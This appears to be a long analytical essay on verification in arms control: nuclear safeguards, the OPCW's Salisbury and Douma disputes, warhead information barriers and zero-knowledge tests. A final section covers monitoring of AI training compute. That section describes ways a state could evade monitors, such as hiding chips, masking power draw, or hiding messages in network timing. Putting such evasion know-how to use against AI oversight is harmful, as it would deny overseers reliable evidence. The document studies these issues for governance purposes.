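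States want this secrecy partly to protect companies. A firm that has spent decades improving its uranium centrifuges does not want its competitors' governments to read the plans. The agreement lets a state keep especially sensitive designs on its own premises, where inspectors can examine them but not take them away. In the United States, when a firm asks for special handling of its information, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) weighs the firm's competitive position against the country's duty to cooperate.

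The other reason is security. Centrifuge plans would help a country that wanted to make bomb material, and a list of plutonium stores would help a thief. Sharing such data with every member could spread the capability the treaty is meant to contain. Seismograms carry no comparable risk, since no one could learn to build a bomb from them.

Members can still press the agency to report more. In late 2024 the Board asked for a full assessment of Iran's past and present nuclear activities, and the director general supplied it in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Governments can compare such a report with their own intelligence, but they have no right to the camera recordings or sample results it is based on.

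The Board works from what the director general reports. If it finds that the agency cannot verify that a state has diverted no nuclear material, it can take the matter to the UN Security Council. It does not have to prove that the state built or even planned a weapon. The accused state may join the Board's discussion, but it cannot take this finding to arbitration, as it can most other disputes about its agreement. So governments reach the final verdict, as they do under the test ban, but they reach it together and on evidence that the agency's staff have selected.

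Iran shows how much everyone depends on the inspectors' access under this arrangement. The United States and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. After these attacks, Iran told the agency in February 2026 that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (IAEA, 2026). The agency stopped verification in Iran after a second round of attacks began on 28 February. In June, it told its members in a confidential report that it could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was. The public learned this because the Associated Press saw the report, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog says it has been unable to inspect Iranian facilities* (2026).

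The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), an American research group, complained that the report gave less detail about the uranium's location than the director general, Rafael Grossi, had given in interviews. It is odd that members could learn more from the press than from the agency, but a precise account of the locations would have helped anyone planning to bomb or steal the material.

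### Two inspectorates and one camera

In most of the European Union, Euratom and the IAEA inspect the same nuclear plants. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, began supervising nuclear material in 1958, twelve years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, and its inspectors work for the European Commission. At first, IAEA inspectors observed Euratom's at work or joined them in mixed teams, which wasted a great deal of effort. Thorstensen and Chitumbo estimate in *Safeguards in the European Union* that the two bodies together took more than 600 samples in 1990, when about half as many would have been enough.

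In 1992 the IAEA and Euratom agreed that one person would do each inspection job and both inspectorates would use the result, with quality checks. They also began to share instruments and laboratories, and to review surveillance recordings together in Luxembourg. The IAEA's yearly effort in the countries concerned fell from about 3,000 person-days to about 1,200, partly because two large plants closed.

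Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, told the Board that the agency could accept a partnership but could not delegate its work. It had to have all the necessary information and reach its own conclusions. Each inspectorate therefore decides which checks it needs and what the results mean. But if one inspector misreads a label and both bodies use that entry, their separate conclusions will contain the same mistake. Outsiders cannot judge how well the quality checks prevent this, because neither body publishes the underlying readings.

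In the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026), Mildenstein, a legal officer at the European Commission, describes a case that shows what a second inspectorate can add. IAEA inspectors using their wider access rights found nuclear material that was missing from a plant's accounts. The operator had earlier reported the material as used up, discarded or transferred to waste. The IAEA took no enforcement action, but the Commission, which can punish operators, issued a warning in June 2021. The inspectors found the material by going to look, and a second analyst who only read the accounts would presumably have missed it.

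Argentina and Brazil, once nuclear rivals, set up a similar arrangement in 1991 with a joint inspectorate, ABACC. Its secretariat has six members from each country. Inspectors from each country check the other's plants. Most inspectors work in their own country's nuclear industry and serve ABACC only for particular missions, so each country has experts who have seen inside the other's plants. But ABACC's secretariat evaluates the results, not the inspectors' home governments.

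ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) counts 112 inspections and 61 visits to check plant designs in 2024, and finds no evidence that either country broke the agreement. ABACC owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries. It shares such equipment with the IAEA, and both use the same software to audit plant records. ABACC's secretary, Marzo (2025), says the two bodies still draw independent conclusions.

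### Sharing an instrument with a possible cheat

An inspectorate must be able to rely on a shared instrument without trusting its partner. *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009) describes the IAEA's approach to sharing equipment with plant operators and with national or regional authorities. Unless the director general orders otherwise, the agency has to treat the partner as a potential adversary with a state's computing power, expert codebreakers and an identical copy of the equipment to practise on.

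The sensor and its cables therefore sit inside a tamper-evident enclosure, under the agency's seals or joint seals. The partner may open it only when the agency is present. The equipment authenticates the data before they leave the enclosure, and only the agency may install software updates. The agency must treat any unencrypted data that leave the enclosure as already shared.

The IAEA generally avoids sharing data, but almost every joint arrangement requires some sharing. Tolk and Zendel want the operator to declare how much material it holds before seeing the data, because an operator who sees the data first could hide a removal. Suppose a tank holds 100 kilograms and the instrument, through normal error, reads 98. The operator could declare 98 and remove 2 kilograms, and the declaration would still match the record. The test-ban network does not need this rule because host states do not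 declare earthquakes in advance.

Live data can also help a cheat by showing when an instrument has failed. If a motion sensor switches on a camera, the data may show how slowly someone has to move to avoid setting off the sensor, so the equipment has to disguise the trigger signal.

An inspectorate can also copy data from the operator's own instruments. *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* (Finch, Hamel and colleagues, 2019) describes a device that sits as close to the sensor as possible and sends inspectors an authenticated copy of every byte, while the original data continues to the operator. Engineers have tested it at Springfields, a British nuclear fuel site. Finch and colleagues suggest using such copies in plants that seal spent fuel for burial, where cranes already record the weight and movement of each load and the figures are unlikely to be secret.

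### One sample, several laboratories

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) also reports central findings, but it sends samples to its member states' laboratories for analysis. These laboratories must keep passing tests on samples whose contents the organisers know. The standard is three As, or two As and a B, in a laboratory's last three tests (OPCW, 2024). A laboratory that fails receives no more real samples and may lose its designation, at least temporarily. In March 2026, the list for environmental samples contained 29 laboratories in 24 countries (OPCW, 2026).

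The American *Sample Proficiency Test exercise* explains that in a real case, a laboratory receives three unlabelled containers. One holds material from the scene, one is a control and one is a blank. A laboratory that finds a poison in the blank has probably contaminated its equipment. If it misses a chemical that the OPCW put in the control, its method is not sensitive enough. The staff do not know which container is which, so they cannot easily adjust their answer to fit what they expect or what their government would like.

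Laboratories working separately are also unlikely to make the same random error. If each had a 2 per cent chance of wrongly reporting a particular chemical, two would both do so only once in 2,500 cases. But they all depend on the team that collected the material, and if somebody planted a poison at the scene, every competent laboratory would find it.

### The Spiez report

On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. Britain also asked the OPCW to identify the poison, and the organisation's experts took their own samples. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018), four laboratories analysed the samples, and the OPCW sent its report to Britain on 12 April and, at Britain's request, to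 all the other members. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the poison but did not say who had used it.

Two days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Moscow had confidential information from one of the laboratories, at Spiez in Switzerland. Citing a laboratory report of 27 March, he said the samples contained BZ, an incapacitating chemical, and a precursor to it. According to CTV News' *OPCW chief rejects Russia claim of 2nd Salisbury nerve agent*, he added that NATO countries had possessed BZ and that Russia had never developed it.

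The OPCW's director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, replied on 18 April that the organisation's own laboratory had put the precursor, called 3Q, in the control sample, and that it had nothing to do with the material from Salisbury. Spiez could not settle the matter because its contract with the OPCW prevented it from confirming or denying anything, according to a spokesman quoted in Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018). The OPCW had also refused a Russian request to name the laboratories involved.

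Üzümcü's explanation is convincing, because a control sample is meant to test whether laboratories detect a planted chemical. Lavrov's claim was misleading without the list showing which container was which, much as a telemetry tape is without its key. But the public had to trust the OPCW's account of that list. The OPCW could have made its account checkable by publishing a hash of the list, with random digits added, before the laboratories began work. Releasing the list afterwards would have proved that nobody had invented the control sample's contents in response to Lavrov, without requiring the laboratories to speak publicly.

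The dispute continued at the United Nations, where Russia circulated its case in its *Letter dated 19 April 2018 from the Permanent Representative* (2018). SIPRI records that China, Iran, Russia, Syria and Venezuela issued a joint statement in June, and that the director-general appealed for unity at a special conference that month. The conference voted 82 to 24, over Russia's opposition, to let the OPCW name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria.

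### Douma

A suspected chemical attack on 7 April 2018 in Douma, a town near Damascus, killed at least 40 people. Verdict reported that OPCW inspectors waited in Damascus after a UN security team sent ahead of them came under fire. They did not reach the site until two weeks after the attack. Their final report, in March 2019, found reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, had been used as a weapon.

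In May 2019 an internal engineering assessment by the OPCW inspector Ian Henderson leaked. Henderson thought two gas cylinders had more likely been placed by hand than fallen from an aircraft, which mattered because the rebels in Douma had no aircraft. Later that year WikiLeaks published messages in which another inspector objected that a draft report had left out important facts. Russia and Syria took up both complaints. Other critics, including the OPCW's first director-general, José Bustani, asked why the organisation had set the dissenting inspectors' analyses aside and wanted the inspectors to present their evidence to the member states.

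Fernando Arias, who had succeeded Üzümcü, responded in February 2020 and stood by the report. He said that Henderson had never belonged to the investigating team, that the other man had left before most of the work was done, and that neither had seen all the evidence. After re-examining the cylinders' fall with outside experts, a separate OPCW team concluded in January 2023 that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped them, but Russia rejected that conclusion too.

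The later investigation is much stronger evidence than Henderson's assessment because its investigators had more material and considered whether someone had staged the scene. Still, the OPCW would have been in a better position in 2019 if it had published the disagreement and its reasons for resolving it as it did. This part of the dispute was about how a metal cylinder breaks a concrete roof, which engineers in any country could have calculated from full measurements of the damage, with little need for laboratory work. The OPCW had good reason to withhold witness statements, since publishing them could have endangered people in Syria, but that reason does not apply to these measurements.

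### Weak states and powerful ones

A central inspectorate is most valuable to countries that could not do the analysis themselves, as is the case for many test-ban members. A government with no nuclear scientists receives the same formal conclusion about its neighbour as the United States does. The IAEA (2014) promises to use uniform procedures for all states with the same type of agreement. In 2024 it reached conclusions for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards, after more than 3,000 checks in the field, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The other 15 had kept an old exemption for countries with very little nuclear material, which leaves the agency too little access to reach a conclusion.

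Powerful states get less from the arrangement and can defy it more easily. Russia had its own chemists, its own intelligence and a veto in the Security Council, so it could reject the OPCW's findings with few consequences. Confidentiality was also a convenient objection for Russia, because the OPCW could not answer it in full without breaking promises to the laboratories and witnesses it relied on.

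Open data would probably not have persuaded Moscow to accept findings against itself or its ally, but it could have helped other governments, as the open recordings did after the Kara Sea tremor. If the OPCW had given every member the Salisbury laboratories' raw readings and the key identifying the sample containers, chemists in India or Brazil could have told their governments whose account was right. But those readings would also have revealed a rare nerve agent's structure, which the OPCW had left out of the public version of its report.

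## Warhead measurements that cannot be shared

Arms treaties between Washington and Moscow have limited missiles, bombers and the warheads mounted on them. An agreement to dismantle the warheads themselves would be harder to verify, because the host state could hand over dummies for destruction and keep the real ones. Inspectors would have to measure the radiation from each object to know that it was a weapon. But Göttsche and Kirchner (2014) think states will very likely refuse any inspection that reveals the design of their warheads, whether or not the inspector's own country has nuclear weapons. The agreement therefore could not give every member the raw data, as the test-ban network does.

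### What a gamma spectrum reveals

Radioactive materials emit gamma rays at characteristic energies, and a gamma spectrum is a count of the rays detected at each energy. On 5 July 1989, American scientists recorded the spectrum of a Soviet warhead aboard the cruiser Slava in the Black Sea. The Natural Resources Defense Council, a private environmental group, had arranged the visit with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and the US government opposed it. The scientists put a germanium detector on the missile's launch tube, about 70 centimetres from the warhead, and measured for a total of 24 minutes.

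Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990), in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*, identified uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the main ingredients of nuclear weapons. Their gamma-ray recording also contains clues to how the weapon is built. According to their figures, a gram of plutonium-239 emits about 137 times as many gamma rays at 414 kiloelectronvolts as at 769, but the detector counted only ten times as many. Lower-energy rays are easier to stop, so the shortfall, once corrected for the detector's sensitivity, shows how much material the rays passed through. Fetter and colleagues fitted a model warhead to measurements at 14 plutonium energies, with the mass and radius of a plutonium shell and the thickness of the layers around it as the unknowns.

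They concluded that such an inspection does not reveal the design in detail. Cochran (1989), in *Black Sea Experiment Only a Start*, agrees that a single reading does not, but thinks that a series taken several centimetres apart might have shown whether the weapon had two stages and how far apart they were. The spectrum also contained unexpected traces of an isotope that forms only in reactors, so the Soviet Union must have made its weapons uranium from reprocessed reactor fuel.

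One short recording through a launch tube therefore revealed fairly little. But a treaty measurement would have to be detailed enough to expose a careful fake, and most of that detail would also describe the real weapon.

The host is not free to waive the secrecy either. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers from helping other countries acquire nuclear weapons, and *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a paper by the two countries, states that unrestricted access to warheads would breach the treaty.

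### From detector to green light

An information barrier lets the equipment record the full spectrum but releases only an agreed answer. Under the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, Russia, the United States and the IAEA designed one for plutonium from dismantled weapons. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) explains how it was meant to work.

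The host places a closed container inside a shielded enclosure with a germanium detector and a neutron counter. A computer uses the gamma rays to calculate the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239, which is low in weapons material. The neutrons come mainly from plutonium-240, so the computer needs both measurements to find the total mass of plutonium. If the neutrons indicate 240 grams of plutonium-240 and the gamma rays show that this isotope makes up 6 per cent of the plutonium, the container holds 4 kilograms of plutonium.

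The computer then checks three attributes: whether plutonium is present, whether the ratio is below 0.1, and whether the mass exceeds an agreed threshold. Only the yes or no answers cross a one-way link to the display outside.

The equipment has no hard drives. It keeps secret data in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off, and its program is stored on read-only chips. A separate circuit, the "security watchdog", cuts the power if anyone opens the equipment during a secret measurement. With unclassified test material, the equipment can run in an open mode that lets inspectors see the raw data. Simple switches, rather than the operator, set the mode, and the type of container may control these switches. They have no data connection to the measuring electronics, which gives inspectors some assurance that the equipment behaves the same way in both modes.

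American laboratories built two prototypes and demonstrated them in 1999 and 2000. Both developed intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when no diagnostic information was available, and the engineers spent much time looking for the causes. Langner and colleagues suggested showing error codes privately to the host, on a display behind a further barrier to reassure inspectors that the host was not using the display to tamper.

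The Russian weapons laboratory VNIIEF built the final version with American money and demonstrated it in 2009, seven years after the initiative ended. Smith and MacArthur (2019) note in *AVNG* that it relied more on software to control access to information than earlier American systems had. It was never used to verify a treaty. As of 2026, no state had attempted to confirm another's dismantling of warheads under an arms control agreement, according to Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*.

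Attributes are also a fairly weak test. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston) points out that once the parties have agreed on the thresholds, the host knows which deceptions will pass. For example, a plain lump of weapons plutonium above the mass threshold would get a green light.

The US national laboratories developed a stricter method that compares each object with a template, a recorded measurement of a genuine warhead. A template can distinguish one type of warhead from another and show that some of the plutonium is missing. If the reference warhead is a fake, however, identical fakes will pass, so the inspectors might choose it at random from the deployed missiles, which a country is unlikely to arm with dummies. The template is also a detailed secret record that somebody has to guard between inspections.

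### Why neither side trusts the box

Britain and Norway began building an information barrier together in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so the partners could not use secret weapons data in the design. Their battery-powered device checks only whether the share of plutonium-239 is high enough for weapons. In 2012 they tested it on plutonium samples at Dounreay in Scotland, with Euratom inspectors present, and then changed the analysis to make it more accurate. They wrote the program in two languages to learn which version was easier to check. In 2015 they still called the device a research tool, and said that in a laboratory it could confirm that plutonium was weapons-grade.

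An exercise in December 2010 showed that inspectors need much more than a working device. Norwegians played inspectors at a British weapons site, and their British hosts refused for security reasons to describe how the warhead container was built. The inspectors therefore could not judge whether someone could fool the detector or bypass the seals, and they left without a suitable inspection strategy.

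As with the sealed box in the valley, the host must certify the device and the inspector must authenticate it, and each has good reason to distrust hardware the other has handled. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) warns that hidden functions in the electronics could pass secrets to the inspectors or make fake warheads pass as real. A modern chip has millions of components about 50 nanometres across, which are too small to check with X-ray imaging. An AI system in the same role would be even harder to examine.

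Tests do not prove that the box is free of tampering. Inspectors can test it only on unclassified material, which may be very different from a warhead. A dishonest host could build a box that passes every such test but always shows green when it detects a faint extra gamma ray, and then hide a source of that ray in fake warheads. Langner and colleagues proposed an electronic simulator that would let inspectors feed their own artificial detector signals into the box. This would widen the range of tests, but inspectors would still have to guess which signal triggers the false result.

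### Simpler parts and random choice

One remedy is to build the box from parts that people can inspect. Some researchers have proposed using computers from the 1980s, whose components are larger. Kowitt and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, object that somebody still has to authenticate the software these computers run. They built a circuit from about 500 ordinary parts, each around a centimetre in size, with no digital processor or software. An inspector can X-ray the parts or cut them open.

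Their circuit counts neutrons that have passed through the object. Slower neutrons arrive later, so arrival time indicates energy, and uranium-235 absorbs many of the neutrons that would otherwise arrive about 56 millionths of a second after the pulse. The circuit counts only neutrons arriving between 54 and 58 millionths of a second after the pulse. In a separate run, it counts only those arriving in a later period, at energies where uranium absorbs few. It discards the rest of the signal before anyone can record it. Only 15 of the circuit's parts carry the full signal.

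The ratio between the two count rates was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake. The difference is about six times its margin of error. The inspector sees these numbers and could use them to estimate how much uranium-235 a warhead contains. To prevent that, the host puts a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam for both the reference and the object under test. The inspector can compare the totals but cannot separate the foil's contribution from the warhead's. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes a similar foil in a method that uses gamma rays.

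Kowitt and colleagues tested flat plates, not weapon-shaped objects, and have not yet tried fakes that differ from the reference only in shape. They also acknowledge that someone could tamper with a part at the factory, and that nobody has worked out how to authenticate the detector and power supply.

Random selection reduces the need to examine the hardware in use. Kowitt and colleagues recommend that the inspecting side supply several identical copies of the equipment. The host picks all but two and takes them apart to look for hidden functions, and the parties use the remaining two interchangeably. Kowitt and colleagues put the chance of an undetected substitution at 2/[n(n − 1)] for n copies, or about 2 per cent for ten.

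That is the chance that two doctored copies both escape. A single doctored copy among the ten escapes one time in five, and one may be enough to leak a secret. Using a hundred copies cuts the chance of a single doctored copy escaping to 2 per cent, but at considerable expense. In the variant by MacArthur and colleagues described earlier, the inspector takes a copy home, which protects against a dishonest host in the same way.

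Joint construction also helps, because each side then knows what the box should contain. Norway and the United Kingdom recommend it, but they found that satisfying both sides about the equipment, and then guarding it so that neither could alter it, was elaborate and slow.

### Counts that add up to nothing

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a measurement whose result contains no secrets. Their *Nature* paper, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, uses an idea from cryptography, the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that two objects are the same.

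The host shines neutrons through an object onto a row of detectors. Dense parts stop more neutrons, so the counts form a shadow picture of the inside, which nobody may see. Before the inspection, the host therefore secretly loads each detector with the "negative" of the picture. Suppose the parties agree that every detector should end with 1,000 counts:

| Detector | Secret preload | Genuine warhead adds | Total | Fake adds | Total |
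|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Middle | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 900 | 1,200 |
| Right | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |

The genuine warhead produces a flat row that the inspector could have predicted without any measurement. The fake has too little material in the middle. Counts around 1,000 normally vary by about 32, the square root of 1,000, so 1,200 is far outside the expected range.

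The random variation must not reveal anything either. The host also creates the preload with neutrons, so the preload varies too, and each total varies just as 1,000 ordinary counts would. If the left detector started with exactly 700 counts every time, only the other 300 would vary, by about 17. After enough repetitions, an inspector could infer the 300 from the size of that variation.

A cheating host could prepare a preload that matches the fake. To counter this, the inspector decides at the last moment which preloaded set of detectors goes with which object. Suppose one object is the genuine reference and the other a fake, with one matching preload each. If a mismatch always shows, the host has an even chance of being caught in each round and a 1 in 32 chance of surviving five rounds. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston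 and colleagues (2016) consider ten objects, nine of them fakes, and allow a mismatch to go undetected 10 per cent of the time. The host then has up to a 19 per cent chance of escaping detection in a single round (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1).

Philippe and colleagues also built the system. Their detectors are tubes of gel filled with liquid droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them. The tubes contain no electronics, keep their bubble count between exposures and can be reset by applying pressure. The test used aluminium and steel cubes in place of the warhead, and seven detectors recorded up to about 1,200 bubbles each.

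An object identical to the reference gave a flat row, within the expected variation. The system easily detected a reversed arrangement, an added steel cube and a missing one. An aluminium cube in place of a steel one was harder to detect. A genuine object would give a row at least that uneven 1.3 per cent of the time, so inspectors who had agreed to reject only results with a probability below 1 per cent would have accepted this fake. The experiment used no nuclear material and measured each object from only one angle.

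This approach restores a little of the national analysis that an ordinary information barrier rules out. The inspector receives the actual counts instead of a coloured light, and can in principle take them home and apply any statistical test.

### Failed tests, and the countries outside the room

Sandia researchers reviewed the proposal in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues). They thought the inspector's last-minute choice could be useful with many kinds of detector, but found that the secrecy holds only while everything goes well. An object that does not match reveals part of the preload. Suppose the inspectors want proof that the system can reject a fake, and the host offers a block known to add 900 counts to the middle detector. The inspectors see 1,200, subtract 900, and learn that the preload was 300 and that the real warhead adds 700. If the neutron source fails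 to switch on, the detectors show the whole preload.

Small errors could leak secrets more slowly. If the warhead always stands a millimetre to the left of its intended position, each result may look flat, but an inspector who keeps and averages many results could begin to see the warhead's edges. Marleau and colleagues suggest pooling the detectors' counts without regard to position, though they are not sure even this would be safe. Pooling would also leave the inspectors with less to analyse at home.

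The method appears to need a genuine reference warhead, kept under continuous guard and available at every inspection. Without one, the method shows only that all the objects are alike, and they could all be empty containers. Repetition is also slow, because one neutron measurement may take hours, whereas a computer can repeat a cryptographic proof in seconds.

Other governments would gain little from seeing the results. A cryptographic zero-knowledge proof normally convinces only the person who takes part, because anyone could invent the record afterwards. Marleau and colleagues note that in arms control, third countries may want evidence that the two parties are not colluding. But the record of a successful test is a list of numbers close to 1,000, which the host and the inspector could easily make up together.

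## What counts as raw data when AI training and compute use are monitored

Records of AI training range from ones as open as an aerial photograph to ones as sensitive as a warhead's gamma spectrum. Training means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the program that uses them predicts text or performs tasks well. The largest training runs use thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A treaty might cap the number of arithmetic operations in one run, or require safety tests before a developer releases a model. Baker and colleagues argue that a monitor checking such rules must confirm that the computing a state declares happened as described, and that the state did no other large-scale computing, in known data centres or hidden ones.

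Seven kinds of record could help, listed here roughly from the least intrusive to the most:

| Record | Who makes it | What it shows | What a second state could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and thermal images | Foreign governments, commercial firms | A large building, its power supply and its waste heat | Take and study its own images |
| Electricity use | Grid company or operator | The rough size of the site and when it is busy | Repeat the estimate, if it knows the type of chip |
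| Chip counts and locations | Inspectors, manufacturers, the chips themselves | How much computing the site could do | Compare serial numbers, sales and response times |
| Power readings inside the site | Sensors on racks or chips | How hard the chips work, and in what rhythm | Try its own methods of recognising training |
| Network traffic | Devices on the cables | What enters, leaves or passes between chips | Check volumes, but rarely contents |
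| Saved weights and training logs | Operator, or a secure processor beside the chip | Which model the run produced, and how | Check a run closely, but also copy the model |
| Training data and code | Operator | The exact program the chips ran | Make almost any check, but also learn the developer's methods |

### Photographs, heat and electricity

A satellite operator can photograph a data centre without anyone's permission. The images show the building, its cooling equipment and its power lines, and repeated images show how fast the site is growing. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a thermal image can also show whether the site is running. The images expose few secrets, and two rival governments can each take their own, so neither has to trust that the other's are genuine.

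But satellite images reveal almost nothing about the computing. A hall of chips training a forbidden model may give off the same heat as one answering customers' questions. A state could also put chips in an old factory or underground, release their heat into a river, or run the cooling plant of a half-empty building to make it look busy. Baker and colleagues treat the images only as a supplement to six stronger sources of evidence: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

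Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for hidden data centres, which they think may be hard to detect. They also think that newer training methods will let many sites work as one. The supply chain for advanced chips is narrow, which makes it easier to watch.

The grid company's meter gives a better idea of a site's size. Suppose Ardia and Belmark, the rivals in the rocket-engine example, also agree to limit AI training, and a data centre in Belmark draws 30 megawatts. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, the site holds about 20,000 chips. At 1 kilowatt each it would hold 30,000, and at 2 kilowatts 15,000, so Ardia's analysts need to know which chips Belmark uses. Anyone can repeat this calculation, and the meter readings reveal little beyond the operator's capacity and how fast that capacity is growing. To mislead Ardia, Belmark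 could generate some of the power on site, where the meter would not record it, or have the data centre share a metered connection with an aluminium smelter.

### Finding the chips

Instead of relying on this estimate, inspectors could visit the site, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart think inspections could start immediately because they require no new technology, although inspectors would need access to the buildings.

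As with plutonium, an auditor can compare the stock with the deliveries. If manufacturers' records show that Belmark received 100,000 chips and inspectors find 97,000, the other 3,000 may have broken down or be running somewhere else. Smuggled chips at a hidden site would not appear in either figure, so the comparison is reliable only if the supply chain is well controlled.

A chip could also report its own location. Servers around the world would each send it a message and time the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres from the server. Its owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make the signal travel faster. However, if the owner extracted the private key that signs the replies, another device close to the server could answer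 in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart therefore expect this method to need chips with better protection against tampering.

These response times are well suited to national analysis. Ardia could run its own servers and keep its own timings, and would learn only the general area where each chip is. A full list of chips and buildings is more sensitive, because competitors could use it to see how much computing power a company owns and enemies could use it to choose targets.

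### One set of records, two verdicts

Suppose inspectors confirm that Belmark's site holds 20,000 chips and that one training run used all of them for 90 days. The treaty forbids runs of more than 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 90 days contain 7,776,000 seconds. At full speed, the chips would perform 20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7,776,000 operations, or about 1.6 × 10²⁶, which is roughly three times the limit.

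Chips in a large training run do not reach full speed, because they spend time waiting for data from memory and for results from other chips. Engineers call the share of full speed that they achieve utilisation, and the verdict depends on it:

| Assumed utilisation | Operations in 90 days | Verdict under a limit of 5 × 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | Within the limit |
| 32% | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | At the limit |
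| 40% | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | Violation |
| 50% | 7.8 × 10²⁵ | Violation |

From the same records of chips and time, an analyst in Ardia who assumes 40 per cent utilisation will report a violation, while an analyst in Belmark who assumes 20 per cent will find that the run used less than two thirds of the allowance. Both may be honest. Neither can look up the right percentage, since Baker and colleagues list estimating utilisation for a given program and cluster as an unsolved research problem.

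The other numbers are open to interpretation. Many AI chips work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so "full speed" depends on the number format that Belmark's engineers chose. Developers also save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later, which can add about a third to the work. A run that needed 4.2 × 10²⁵ operations would then perform 5.6 × 10²⁵. The treaty would have to state whether repeated operations count, and whether operations in failed runs count.

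Simple records are enough for a small site. If Belmark had only 6,000 chips, they could perform at most 4.7 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, and no analyst could find a violation in that period. For larger sites, Ardia needs evidence of what the chips were doing.

### Power readings inside the building

Sensors on the power cables inside a data centre could narrow down how heavily the chips are being used, since a busy chip draws more power than an idle one. Power draw also tends to follow a rhythm during training, because the chips calculate for a while, exchange results and then start again together.

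Whether an analyst can see this rhythm depends on how often the sensor takes readings and where it is placed. If the pattern repeats every two seconds, a meter that reports 15-minute averages will show a flat line. To capture the pattern, a sensor must take more than two readings per cycle, which here means more than one a second. A sensor on the main cable measures every machine in the building together, so the pattern from 5,000 chips in training could disappear among 15,000 chips that serve customers. Sensors on each rack would separate the two groups.

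Finer readings also expose more. Thousands of readings a second from a single chip might let an expert infer parts of a model's design, so even an operator keeping to the agreement would have good reason to resist sensors that fast.

Belmark could disguise its work without tampering with the sensors, by running useless calculations during the pauses or smoothing its power demand with batteries. Operators have an innocent reason to do the same, because large swings in demand strain the electricity grid. Scher and Thiergart think that power readings alone will probably not let monitors classify the work of a determined state. They think classification is more likely to succeed if monitors get temporary access to the code, because the monitors could then collect readings from programs whose purpose they know.

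Ardia could test its own methods on Belmark's power readings and might well find a pattern that others had missed. But, as with the tremor at Lop Nur, it would need known examples for comparison. Without examples from the same chips and cooling system, it would have trouble telling an unusual training run from an unusual day of customer traffic.

### Traffic on the cables

The amount of data that chips exchange is sometimes easier to interpret than their power use. During training, groups of chips repeatedly send one another corrections to the model's weights. For a model with 500 billion weights and two bytes for each correction, one full set is a terabyte (a trillion bytes). Answers to customers are much smaller. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, note that chatbot services often send each token (a word or part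 of a word) in its own packaging of about 200 bytes. An answer of 1,000 tokens would then take about 200,000 bytes, so five million such answers would equal one set of corrections.

Scher and Thiergart would restrict what the chips can do by limiting their connections, because training a model across many chips requires more communication than running a trained one. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal connections but an outside connection too slow for joint training with other groups. The chips could still run trained models. Inspectors would have to check the cabling but would not need to see the code. This restriction could become less effective, however, as developers find ways to train models with less communication between sites.

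The contents of the traffic would reveal much more, including customers' private messages, so Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that gives the monitor only hashes of the traffic and leaves the contents with the operator.

Their design also shows how much of a record depends on earlier choices. The device sits between the data centre and the outside world, so it does not capture what the chips send one another. A forbidden calculation would leave no trace in the record until somebody sent the results out. In the preferred position, the device receives traffic after a gateway has removed the outer encryption. If the internal links have their own encryption, the device records scrambled data, and the operator has to keep the keys for later checks.

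The device also changes the timing of the traffic and rewrites some technical fields, such as port numbers, before passing the data on, because a cheat could otherwise hide messages in the timing or the fields. It leaves this connection information out of what it hashes. The precaution is sensible, but it means analysts could not study the original timing later.

### Saved weights, logs and code

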